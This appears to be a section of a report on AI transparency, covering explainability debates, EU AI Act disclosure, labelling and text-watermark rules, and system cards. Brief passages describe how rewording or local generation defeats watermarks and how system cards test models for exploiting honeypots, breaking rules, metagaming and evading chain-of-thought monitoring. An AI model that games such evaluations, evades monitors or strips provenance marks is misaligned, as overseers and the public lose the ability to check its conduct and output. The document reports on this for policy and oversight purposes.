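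People most often justify explanations as a basis for warranted trust, but trust can be warranted without understanding, and understanding can reduce trust. Babic and colleagues point out that people have relied on paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Trust in a medicine comes from trials and from the standing of the bodies that approve it. They also imagine a simple, fully understood algorithm for allocating organs that anyone would trust less once they understood it, because it marks patients down for driving a red sports car.

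Cheon accepts the point about pills but denies that it applies to decisions about people. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon says that a trustworthy party must be competent and respond to the fact that others are counting on it. A machine cannot respond in this way, but the developers, operators and regulators around it can. Applicants count on them for a fair process as well as a good result, and Cheon thinks nobody can confirm fairness while the algorithm is opaque. This last step is weak because an auditor can test for some kinds of unfairness without seeing how the algorithm works.

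### Checking an output instead of explaining it

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further than in 2019 and denies that post-hoc explanations have any ethical value. Robbins starts with whether people can check an output. If software calls a mole cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is, and the patient gains nothing of ethical importance from hearing about the shape of the mole's edge. Similarly, people can check a move in a game by its result. When the program AlphaGo played a very strange move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the rest of the game showed that the move was good.

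Other outputs cannot be checked this way. Robbins calls one group "ideals", meaning attempts to find the best of something, and uses hiring as the main example. Even if the chosen candidate does well, a better one may have been rejected. People therefore need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice, so an explanation would be valuable if it were accurate.

Robbins thinks that post-hoc methods cannot adequately explain a model's decisions. They translate patterns that no human can articulate into terms that humans use, so nobody can check whether the translation is accurate. Robbins compares them to an outside committee that guesses how a hiring committee reached its choice without speaking to its members. Such guesses may be useful in science, where researchers can test them, but they give a recruiter no real control. Robbins advises against using black-box models where people need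 to follow the reasoning.

Robbins also counts generative AI's outputs among those that nobody can verify. On this view, a text, like a work of art, succeeds if it serves its purpose, and the considerations that produced it do not matter. Robbins concedes that people must verify any assertions in the text, but distinguishes this from verifying that the text is correct.

Robbins's "generative" category works poorly when generated text makes claims or is used in a decision. "Verifiable" and "ideal" describe what an output claims, whereas "generative" describes the technology that produced it. If the chatbot tells the applicant that the company will advertise more warehouse jobs in March, somebody can check, so the claim is verifiable. The score "61" is also generated text, but its purpose is to pick the best candidates, which makes it an ideal by Robbins's definition. Perhaps only the tone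 of the rejection email resembles art, while a sentence in it such as "we chose applicants with more experience" is a claim about what happened.

Robbins could accept all this and sort each piece of generated text by what it claims. Factual assertions would then need checking, and scores would need reasons that post-hoc methods cannot reliably give. This version of the argument is better but still has two problems.

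People often do not make checks that they could make. A doctor orders a biopsy for a mole that the software calls cancerous, but probably not for one that it calls harmless, so a missed cancer can go unnoticed. Similarly, a company that uses a tool to score job applicants may never open the CVs of those with low scores. If the tool misses a licence listed on a CV, the applicant is the person best placed to catch the error, but only after learning that the tool recorded no licence. An explanation that exposes such an error has ethical value even if it leaves out most of the calculation.

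The other problem with Robbins's argument is its claim that nobody can assess the translation. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require anyone to read the network, which is to remove the features that an explanation lists. How often post-hoc explanations pass such tests is an empirical question, and Robbins's argument holds only if they never do.

### Good reasons in place of the real ones

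Babic and colleagues share Robbins's low opinion of post-hoc methods but draw a different conclusion. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act, much as ISO and IEC distinguish a rationale from a justification. Their example is a man who gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection. That reason explains what he did, but it does not justify putting other patients at risk when he could have gone to his doctor. Post-hoc methods are meant to reveal a model's motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues argue that they fail to do so. Normative reasons are still available, because people can work out whether a decision was right without knowing what produced it.

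Babic and colleagues compare this with an American appeal court, where the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge was really influenced by a past career as a prosecutor. They conclude that people subject to automated decisions, including hiring decisions, have a right to a justification but not to an explanation. They add that a model can deserve trust without being explainable if it is reliable and justifiable.

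The right, they think, makes little sense for individual trades in high-frequency finance, is strongest where decisions distribute scarce resources, and might apply only on request in other cases. They also think people should write the justifications, because choosing between competing values is a task for human moral reasoning, so the chatbot's paragraph would not qualify, however fluent it is.

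This proposal would improve on much current practice. To justify a rejection, someone at the company would have to give a reason and take responsibility for it, and they might notice while writing it down that the reason was poor. Babic and colleagues accept that justifications can also be used to placate people, and they reject that use.

The appeal court comparison has a limit, noted only in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant, so motivating reasons matter when they are bad enough. A screening tool that marks down foreign-sounding names is comparable to a bribed judge, and sound reasons on paper will not reveal the bias or the bribe. Suppose the tool in effect demands three years' experience from applicants with such names and two years from everyone else. The reason "this job needs three years' experience" would look respectable in every rejection letter,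 and no applicant could see the pattern from a single letter.

Babic and colleagues partly answer this by asking people to justify the distribution of outcomes as well as single decisions. Someone who compared all the rejections would find the double standard, but they would need records of every decision. Relying on justifications therefore reduces the need for explanations but increases the need for documentation. A justification also does little for an applicant contesting the result unless a person reconsiders the case, because rebutting a ground that never influenced the model will not change what the model does next time.

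### Other routes to the same ends

If transparency is a means to an end, something else might achieve the same end. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, uses this point to challenge the idea of a "black box problem". People usually want interpretability in order to achieve some further goal, and Krishnan argues that they should name the goal and consider every way of reaching it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing". Müller makes the same distinction between a cause and a justification. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

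Buijsman sets out three of the goals that Krishnan considers, none of which requires anyone to follow the model's internal workings. To be justified in believing an output, people need a sufficiently reliable system. To prevent discrimination, they can examine how outcomes differ between groups and apply statistical corrections. To combine the output with their own judgement, they need to know which features the system took into account.

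The argument about discrimination is strong. An auditor who suspects that names affect the scores can take a few hundred CVs, change only the names and run them through the tool again. This will show whether names affected the scores of those CVs, which is what mostly matters to applicants and under the law, though it won't show what happens inside the model. A regulator who insisted on interpretability first might wait a long time for evidence that an auditor could get this way in an afternoon.

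Reliability is a less satisfactory substitute, because an accurate model does not guarantee an accurate final decision. Buijsman describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than people without the system, because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed.

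These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that common explanation methods have led to little or no improvement in such studies, and argues that this is because they don't make people understand the system. A few studies have had better results with explanations designed to make outputs easier to check.

Some of the reasons for transparency cannot be met by other means. An applicant cannot learn from group statistics whether the software misread their CV, and one who believes a recruiter read it is still mistaken, however accurate the tool is. Krishnan's argument therefore works best against a general demand for interpretability and has little force against notices or a person's claim to contest a result. MINT's 2025 summary of work by the philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg describes a similar position, that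 a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though explanations sometimes matter.

Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the AI system. Robbins had argued in 2019 that the need for an explanation comes from the decision, and concluded that any decision that needs one should not involve machine learning. Robbins added that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can program the rules themselves. Babic and colleagues answer that people may agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. For instance, a law school might want to use only college grades and an entrance test, but still have to learn from data how best to combine them.

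Buijsman keeps the opaque system but limits its role in decisions. One health insurer lets software approve straightforward claims and sends all the others to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice. Every customer whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the person who made the decision.

The recruiting company could copy this arrangement by letting the model choose some applicants for interview while recruiters read every other CV unaided. The copy would be imperfect, because an insurer can approve one claim without rejecting another, but the company has only five interview places. Each place the model fills is one that other applicants can't have, so those who miss out would have good reason to ask how the model chose.

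### Information without power

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They listed ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure may reach people who have no power to act on it, or an organisation may bury the important facts among many others. They recommended examining the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software.

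An applicant might receive a notice, the scoring criteria and a faithful explanation, then discover that the company accepts no appeals. More information would not help, which is why every ground in the table except avoiding deception requires something besides information. Information still matters, because an appeal is of little use to someone who does not know what to appeal against.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, cite Ananny and Crawford to support governance that accepts some opacity. They would remove avoidable opacity, limit the rest, and rely on audits, review boards and certification for what nobody can explain. In one of their illustrations, a welfare agency rejects claimants without giving reasons. After an audit, it adds specific grounds, references to the rules and a route for appeals, which gives claimants most of what they needed without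 making the algorithm any less complex.

Babic and colleagues compare trust in AI with trust in vaccines, which rests on public health institutions rather than knowledge of biochemistry. The question then becomes whether the institutions deserve that trust, and Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse it. This risk is a further reason to adopt Danaher's suggestion of independent auditors, and to give them the fullest access to weights, records and test data.

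Applicants still need some way to judge the auditors. In O'Neill's view, well-placed trust depends on information that people can assess for themselves, and publishing more information may not help. Nearly everyone who applies for a warehouse job would be unable to assess a 200-page technical report. They might be able to assess a short statement of who tested the tool for bias, who paid for the test, what the testers found and where an applicant can complain.

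## Telling people that AI is involved: notices, labels and hidden marks

Avoiding deception is the easiest reason for transparency for a company to satisfy, because one plain sentence saying that AI is involved is often enough. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required many organisations that build or use generative AI to give such notices. It also requires hidden marks in the content their systems produce.

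Two documents explain how to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, interpret the article with long lists of examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 June, sets out which marks to use, where to put a label and how to test the results. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts its measures as a way to demonstrate compliance. Organisations that do not sign must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

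### Who must do what, and since when

| Duty | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Obvious cases |
| Mark, 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates or alters audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make the mark detectable | Standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the input |
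| Notice, 50(3) | Deployer of a system that infers emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data | Tell people that the system is operating | None beyond law enforcement |
| Label, 50(4) | Deployer that makes a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Lighter rules for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Label, 50(4) | Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Human review combined with editorial responsibility |

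Each duty also has an exception for law enforcement. An undercover AI agent need not disclose that it is AI if the law authorises its use, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must.

All five duties apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. As Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, that grace period ended on 2 December. It did not cover notices, so an older chatbot had to identify itself from August even if its text carried no mark until December. Nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before August. An article that AI wrote in July still needs a label if a website published it in September, unless an editor reviewed it.

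Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

### What counts as a notice

The company's recruitment chatbot clearly falls under the first duty, and the company must comply as its provider because it runs the service under its own name. Suppose the chatbot opens with "Hi, I'm Maya, your recruitment assistant", and a line of small print adds "This system uses LLMs". The European Commission would accept neither statement, even if both were true. "Assistant" is ambiguous, and a human name makes it more so. The small print mentions a technology but doesn't make clear that people are talking to a machine. "You are interacting with an AI system", shown prominently before the first exchange, would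 be enough.

Article 50(5) requires all this information to be "clear and distinguishable" and to be given no later than the first interaction or exposure. According to the Commission, clear information is noticeable, accessible and easy for the person concerned to understand, and distinguishable information stands apart from its surroundings. A disclosure in the fourteenth paragraph of the terms of use therefore does not meet the requirement, and neither does a general banner reading "Services on this website use AI" on a site that offers many services. Even an accurate disclosure does not meet the legal duty if its readers cannot understand it.

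One notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to forget or to come to harm, as with AI companions, health or financial advice, and systems that children use. A chatbot must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Too many notices would be a problem, though, because people learn to ignore banners they see constantly.

The Act's exception for obvious cases applies where it is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from consumer law, that they are interacting with AI. The provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then judge whether it would be obvious to an average member of that group. The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It accepts a coding assistant that only professional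 developers can use, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. It rejects the ordinary helpdesk chatbot, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when it answers them.

The Commission adds that providers cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to members of the public, including children or people who know little about AI, who would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI. Under this reading, the exception would rarely apply to consumer products. A court might give more weight to the words "reasonably well-informed", but a provider would gain almost nothing by testing this, because the notice need only be one sentence long.

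### Agents that act for somebody else

AI agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or handle correspondence often deal with people who never chose to use AI. When a job applicant's agent emails a recruiter to arrange an interview date, for example, the European Commission expects the agent to disclose both that it is an AI system and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure is probably more useful to a recruiter who wants to know whether the agreed date binds anybody.

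An agent's developer often cannot predict whom the agent will interact with. If the recruiter's inbox has its own agent, the two agents may exchange ten messages before a person reads one, and exchanges that no person sees need no notice. The Commission's solution is to design the agent to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. It must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

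A written claim to represent somebody is easy to fake. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets, which store verifiable electronic credentials, could confirm who an agent is and what it has authority to do.

### Labels on deepfakes

Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that closely resembles an existing person, place, event or other thing, and that somebody could mistake for genuine or true. The European Commission takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify. The definition covers a synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff, but not one of mice arguing about cheese. A deepfake need not be intended to deceive. A generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can also count, which brings a good deal of ordinary advertising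 under the rule.

The test for deepfakes protects more people than the one for chatbots. A deepfake needs a label even if it would deceive only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or the elderly.

Films and satire have lighter disclosure requirements. A studio that uses AI to recreate a dead actor must still disclose it, but can do so in the credits or on the ticket, where the notice doesn't spoil the work. The lighter requirements apply only to works that are clearly artistic. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies.

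The label must be visible without a click. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for the capital letters "AI" as its main element, placed, for instance, in the top right corner of an image. In a video, the label appears at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late and share clips. Audio without a screen needs a short spoken disclaimer. The EU offers free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, icons with such a word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than those without. Noticing the label doesn't necessarily help people judge the content better.

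The labelling duty does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity, even if it goes on social media. It also does not apply to a platform that only passes on other people's content, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. A private person's fake video of a politician can therefore circulate unlabelled without breaching Article 50. The provider of the video generator still has to mark the file, so whether viewers find out depends largely on whether the platform reads the mark and displays a notice. The largest platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and prominent labels are one measure they can choose.

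### Public-interest text and real editorial review

AI-written text needs a visible label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission's examples include a newspaper's summary of a town council decision and a weather service's storm warning. Fantasy novels, private correspondence and most product descriptions do not need a visible label.

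The label is not required if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Almost any publisher could claim that someone had looked at the text, so the Commission sets a minimum standard for the review. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. Spelling checks, reviews by another AI system and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count. The exception no longer applies if the publisher lets AI make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

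Proving that such a review took place is harder. Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories that are not established media to name whoever holds editorial responsibility, which tells readers whom to hold accountable, and to describe the staff and procedures they use. They do not ask for a record of each review, so an inspector could confirm that a website has an editor and a policy and still not know whether the editor checked the article on diets and heart disease.

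Under the exception, a news article written entirely by AI needs no label if an editor has reviewed it carefully, so readers cannot conclude from a missing label that a human wrote it.

### What Article 50 does not require

These duties cover only the fact that AI is involved. They do not require reasons for an output or access to a model's internals. The European Commission states that the deployer of a system that infers emotions must announce that the system is operating, but that Article 50 does not require the deployer to say why. The marking duty also does not cover an agent's intermediate steps, including its chain of thought.

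An organisation can comply fully with these rules and still tell the rejected applicant little about its use of AI. The score "61" needs no mark because the Commission excludes short sequences of numbers. The scoring requires no notice under Article 50 because the applicant never interacts with the software that does it.

The rejection email is a borderline case. If software writes it, sends it and answers replies, the applicant is interacting with AI and must be told. If the recruiter properly reviews the draft and sends it, no notice is required. A message that accepts no replies probably needs no notice either, because the Commission's definition of interaction requires that a two-way exchange be possible. The email needs no label because it is private correspondence, and at under 150 words it may be too short for a hidden mark.

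The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, but it can then give a made-up reason for the rejection without breaching Article 50.

Other rules fill part of this gap. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used, and the Act counts recruitment tools as high-risk. That duty is not yet in force, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives December 2027 as the earliest date for the high-risk rules. Until then, the AI Act guarantees that the applicant will be told that a chatbot is discussing the rejection with them, but not that software contributed to it.

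### Signed metadata

A mark has to withstand attempts to remove it, and each technique fails in a different way. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore ask for both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and documents.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. When an image generator saves a picture, it adds a record that AI produced the picture, often with the name of the tool and the time. The software then computes a short fingerprint of the picture and the record, and signs it with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the record since, the new fingerprint doesn't match the signed one and the check fails.

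A valid signature is strong evidence, but the record is stored alongside the image, and anyone can remove it. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some websites strip metadata from uploads. Plain text in a chat window has nowhere to put metadata, so the code accepts a single layer of marking for it.

### A statistical watermark, step by step

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, software can shift thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector recognises. Text has no such fine detail to adjust, because each character is either there or not. But a language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and its choices among them can carry a watermark.

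John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple design in 2023. In outline, it works as follows.

1. Before each new token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two halves. The split looks random, but the same key and token always produce the same one.
2. The software raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half, the favoured half, and rescales so that the total is again 100 per cent.
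3. It draws the next token as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the same key reconstructs every split and counts how many tokens came from the favoured half.

After "We regret that we cannot" in the rejection email, the next word has a 60 per cent chance of being "offer", a 30 per cent chance of being "progress" and a 10 per cent chance of being "take". If the favoured half contains "progress" and "take", and the software doubles their weight, then after rescaling "offer" and "progress" each have a chance of about 43 per cent and "take" has about 14 per cent. Any of the three still makes a normal sentence, and no reader could tell from one word that the software had changed the weights.

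The evidence builds up over many words. In a text of 200 tokens without a watermark, about 100 would fall in the favoured half by chance. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 100, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or 7.07. If the detector finds 130, the excess of 30 divided by 7.07 gives a z-score of 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 70,000 would reach 130 by chance.

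If somebody rewords the text and the count drops to 112, the z-score falls to 1.7. About one in 20 unmarked texts would score at least that high. The same arithmetic explains the other ways a mark can become harder to detect.

| Text | Tokens | In favoured half | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked text as generated | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| The same text, reworded | 200 | 112 | 100 | 1.7 |
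| A short extract at the original rate | 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.9 |
| The original inside 600 unmarked tokens | 800 | 430 | 400 | 2.1 |
| A longer text at the original rate | 800 | 520 | 400 | 8.5 |

At a fixed rate, the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long scores twice as high. Short texts are therefore a problem. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt texts of fewer than 200 tokens, and expect this threshold to fall as methods improve.

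The threshold a detector's owner chooses affects both how many honest writers are accused and how much AI text is missed. A university that treated 112 favoured tokens out of 200 as proof would accuse about 500 students for every 10,000 honest essays of that length. If it required 130, it would probably accuse none of them, but it would miss a student who had reworded the AI's text.

The calculation also assumes that each token is an independent trial. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same words give the same split every time, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

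Watermarks are weakest where the model has little choice about the next token. If one token is 99 per cent certain, doubling the weight of the alternative raises its probability only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A list of names and dates therefore carries a much weaker mark than a chatty paragraph of the same length.

### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a text watermark in August 2026, critics complained that any interference with word choice must harm the writing. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Anthropic also says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Both have a stake in the answer, but the way the watermark works gives some reason to believe them.

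The design above changes the odds of "offer" from 60 to 43 per cent, but other designs leave the odds unchanged. Software normally uses a random number to pick each token, and it can instead compute that number from a secret key and the preceding text. "Offer" would then still come up about 60 per cent of the time across many different contexts, and somebody with the key could check whether the choices fit it. Anthropic's method appears to be of this general type. According to The Free Press Journal, the key is used when Claude has several equally natural ways to complete a sentence. The mark adds no hidden characters, and Uuk notes that it contains nothing that would identify a user or a chat.

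### Who can run the detector

People can't check for a watermark without a detector, so Article 50 requires providers to make a detector available. Each detector normally recognises only its own provider's mark. For example, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions a trial tool from Meta that helps people find out whether an image came from Meta AI. Someone checking a suspicious picture would therefore have to try one company's tool after another.

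Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this. Signatories can build a shared detector or a common way to pass queries between detectors. They can also add a public signpost, a second mark that shows which detector to use. Detectors must be free for most users and must show whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else.

For plain text, signatories can restrict the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, because the results are less reliable and could mislead. This caution is reasonable because a z-score falls quickly after a little editing. But it also means a university might be able to test an essay when the student it accuses cannot. The applicant could likewise be unable to check the company's email, even if it were long enough to carry a mark.

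Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls hidden watermarking "Machine-Only Transparency" because a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. That is a fair description of a hidden mark on its own, but the objection is weaker where a platform uses the mark to add a visible label.

Forensic detection needs no mark. It looks for traces that generation leaves behind, such as unusual statistical patterns in an image. Bontcheva and colleagues judged these methods too immature to meet the Act's requirements and made them optional. Providers can also keep a log or fingerprints of what their systems produce and compare suspicious content with those records. This works well on exact copies but involves storing information about what people generate, so the code requires limits on what providers keep and for how long.

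### What a result does and does not prove

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's own warning that Claude's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A recruiter who finds the mark in a cover letter might therefore conclude that Claude wrote it when Claude only corrected the grammar. Article 50 doesn't require a mark after grammar correction or translation, because the ideas remain the author's. The mark can still appear because it is based on the model's choice of words, and a model that returns a corrected letter has generated the whole letter again.

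A negative result proves even less. If a detector finds nothing, a human may have written the text, somebody may have reworded it, or it may come from another company's model or one that the writer downloaded. Open-source systems have no exemption from Article 50, but anyone who runs the drawing step on their own computer can easily remove a watermark that depends on it. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage developers to build watermarks into the model itself, but do not require it.

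A mark also doesn't show whether the content is true, a distinction United Nations University makes in the title of its comment on Claude's watermark, *Provenance, Not Proof*. For example, a storm warning written by AI can be marked and accurate, while a lie written by a person can have no mark.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well any of these marks work. The code requires low error rates but doesn't set a number, and providers test against their own benchmarks until common ones exist. So two companies could both report "high reliability" while wrongly flagging human work as AI-generated at quite different rates.

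### China and California

China's labelling measures impose duties on the platforms that distribute content, whereas Article 50 only encourages them to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the measures with three other agencies, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden ones in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. These three grades convey uncertainty better than a plain yes or no. A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

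California has separate disclosure laws for different AI products. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that it is not human. The state's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, offer the option of a visible one, and supply a free public detector. The marking rules don't cover text, which is the most common kind of AI content and has the least reliable watermarks.

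A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data, which would bring California closer to China on this point.

A user's country may matter less for hidden marks than for labels. Axios reports that Anthropic is marking content wherever it offers Claude, so a user in Brazil gets a watermark because of a European law.

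### Whether anyone complies

Evidence from Europe so far consists mostly of promises. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that promised to mark AI-generated content. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney are not on the marking list, though they could comply by other means. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of models launched in the EU from 2 August onwards. These commitments don't measure how much AI content now carries a working mark, or how many deployers label what they should.

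Missing labels will be hard to count because researchers can count only the AI videos they recognise, and they may never recognise a convincing fake that has no label. Estimates of the share of AI videos without labels will therefore probably be too low. Some missing labels also matter more than others. A political campaign does viewers little harm by failing to label a generic AI crowd scene, but a great deal by failing to label an invented speech.

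## Publishing facts about a model: documentation and training data

Even a perfect watermark shows only that AI produced a piece of content. Before the recruiting company lets a rented language model score job applications, it needs to know what the model learned from, what the developer tested and where the model tends to fail. Developers who publish these facts do so in documentation.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

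A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the name from the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who assembled the data answer dozens of questions about why they collected it, what it contains, whether the people in it consented and what it should not be used for. Datasheets are meant for people deciding whether to train a model on the data. If nine in ten CVs in a dataset came from men, for example, a developer would want to know that before using it to build a screening tool.

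Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as documents of a page or two in which developers describe a trained model to people who might use it. A model card lists the model's intended uses, known limits and test results. The results should be broken down by group, because an average can hide poor performance for one group. For example, a screening tool that correctly assesses 95 per cent of 1,000 applicants might correctly assess 97 per cent of the 900 with familiar names but only 77 per cent of the other 100.

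A system card describes a model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Only Fable is on general release, and customers could not learn from a description of the model alone which requests Fable will refuse.

The developer usually writes all three documents about its own work. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) classifies model cards and system cards as explainability tools. This report calls them documentation because a card does not explain why an applicant scored 61.

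### Inside a current system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is far longer than a model card in the original sense. Its first nine chapters run to page 70 and cover harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, health advice, false statements and alignment, which here means whether the model stays within its instructions and deals honestly with users. One alignment test checks whether the model exploits a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. Another involves a broken search tool.

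The longest chapter, at about 28 pages, covers monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's chain of thought. The next chapter assesses the most dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the successor models, those capabilities are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

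The September card's chapter on data and training starts on page 6 and is about one page long, shorter than a datasheet for a single dataset would usually be. None of the headings in the first nine chapters mentions bias, fairness or employment, although the main purpose of the original model cards was to compare groups. After reading all 70 pages, the recruiting company might still have to test for itself whether foreign-sounding names lower a score.

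Anthropic's cards have similar gaps. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lengthy but lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Outsiders can check some of the September card's claims. HealthBench, the test behind part of the health chapter, is public, so anyone with paid access to the model could rerun the test and compare the scores. Small differences would prove little, because the model's answers vary and OpenAI may have used different settings.

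To check other claims, readers depend on a few organisations that had special access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested alignment and monitorability, and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, also tested alignment. Their sections are better evidence than OpenAI's own statements, although OpenAI published those sections in its own document.

The remaining claims rest on records that only the company holds. One section measures false statements in conversations that users had flagged. Another forecasts misbehaviour by simulating internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A third covers "metagaming" during training, which no outsider observed. These may be the most informative results in the card because they come closest to real use, but readers cannot repeat them.

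Critics can still dispute the reasoning in a published system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regularly reviews these cards at length, and one section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". The complaint may or may not be fair, but Mowshowitz could not have made it if the risk assessment had been unpublished.

### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

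The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be used in many different products. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching Article 50. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

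The public summary follows an official template. The provider lists the main datasets and describes any licensed, user-supplied or synthetic data. It must also name the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content taken, though smaller firms can name fewer. The list would probably include a large newspaper's site but not a small blog. The provider reports the size of its text data only by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two providers could tick the same box even if one had used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

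California has two laws on the subject, both in effect since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The AI company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would expose trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

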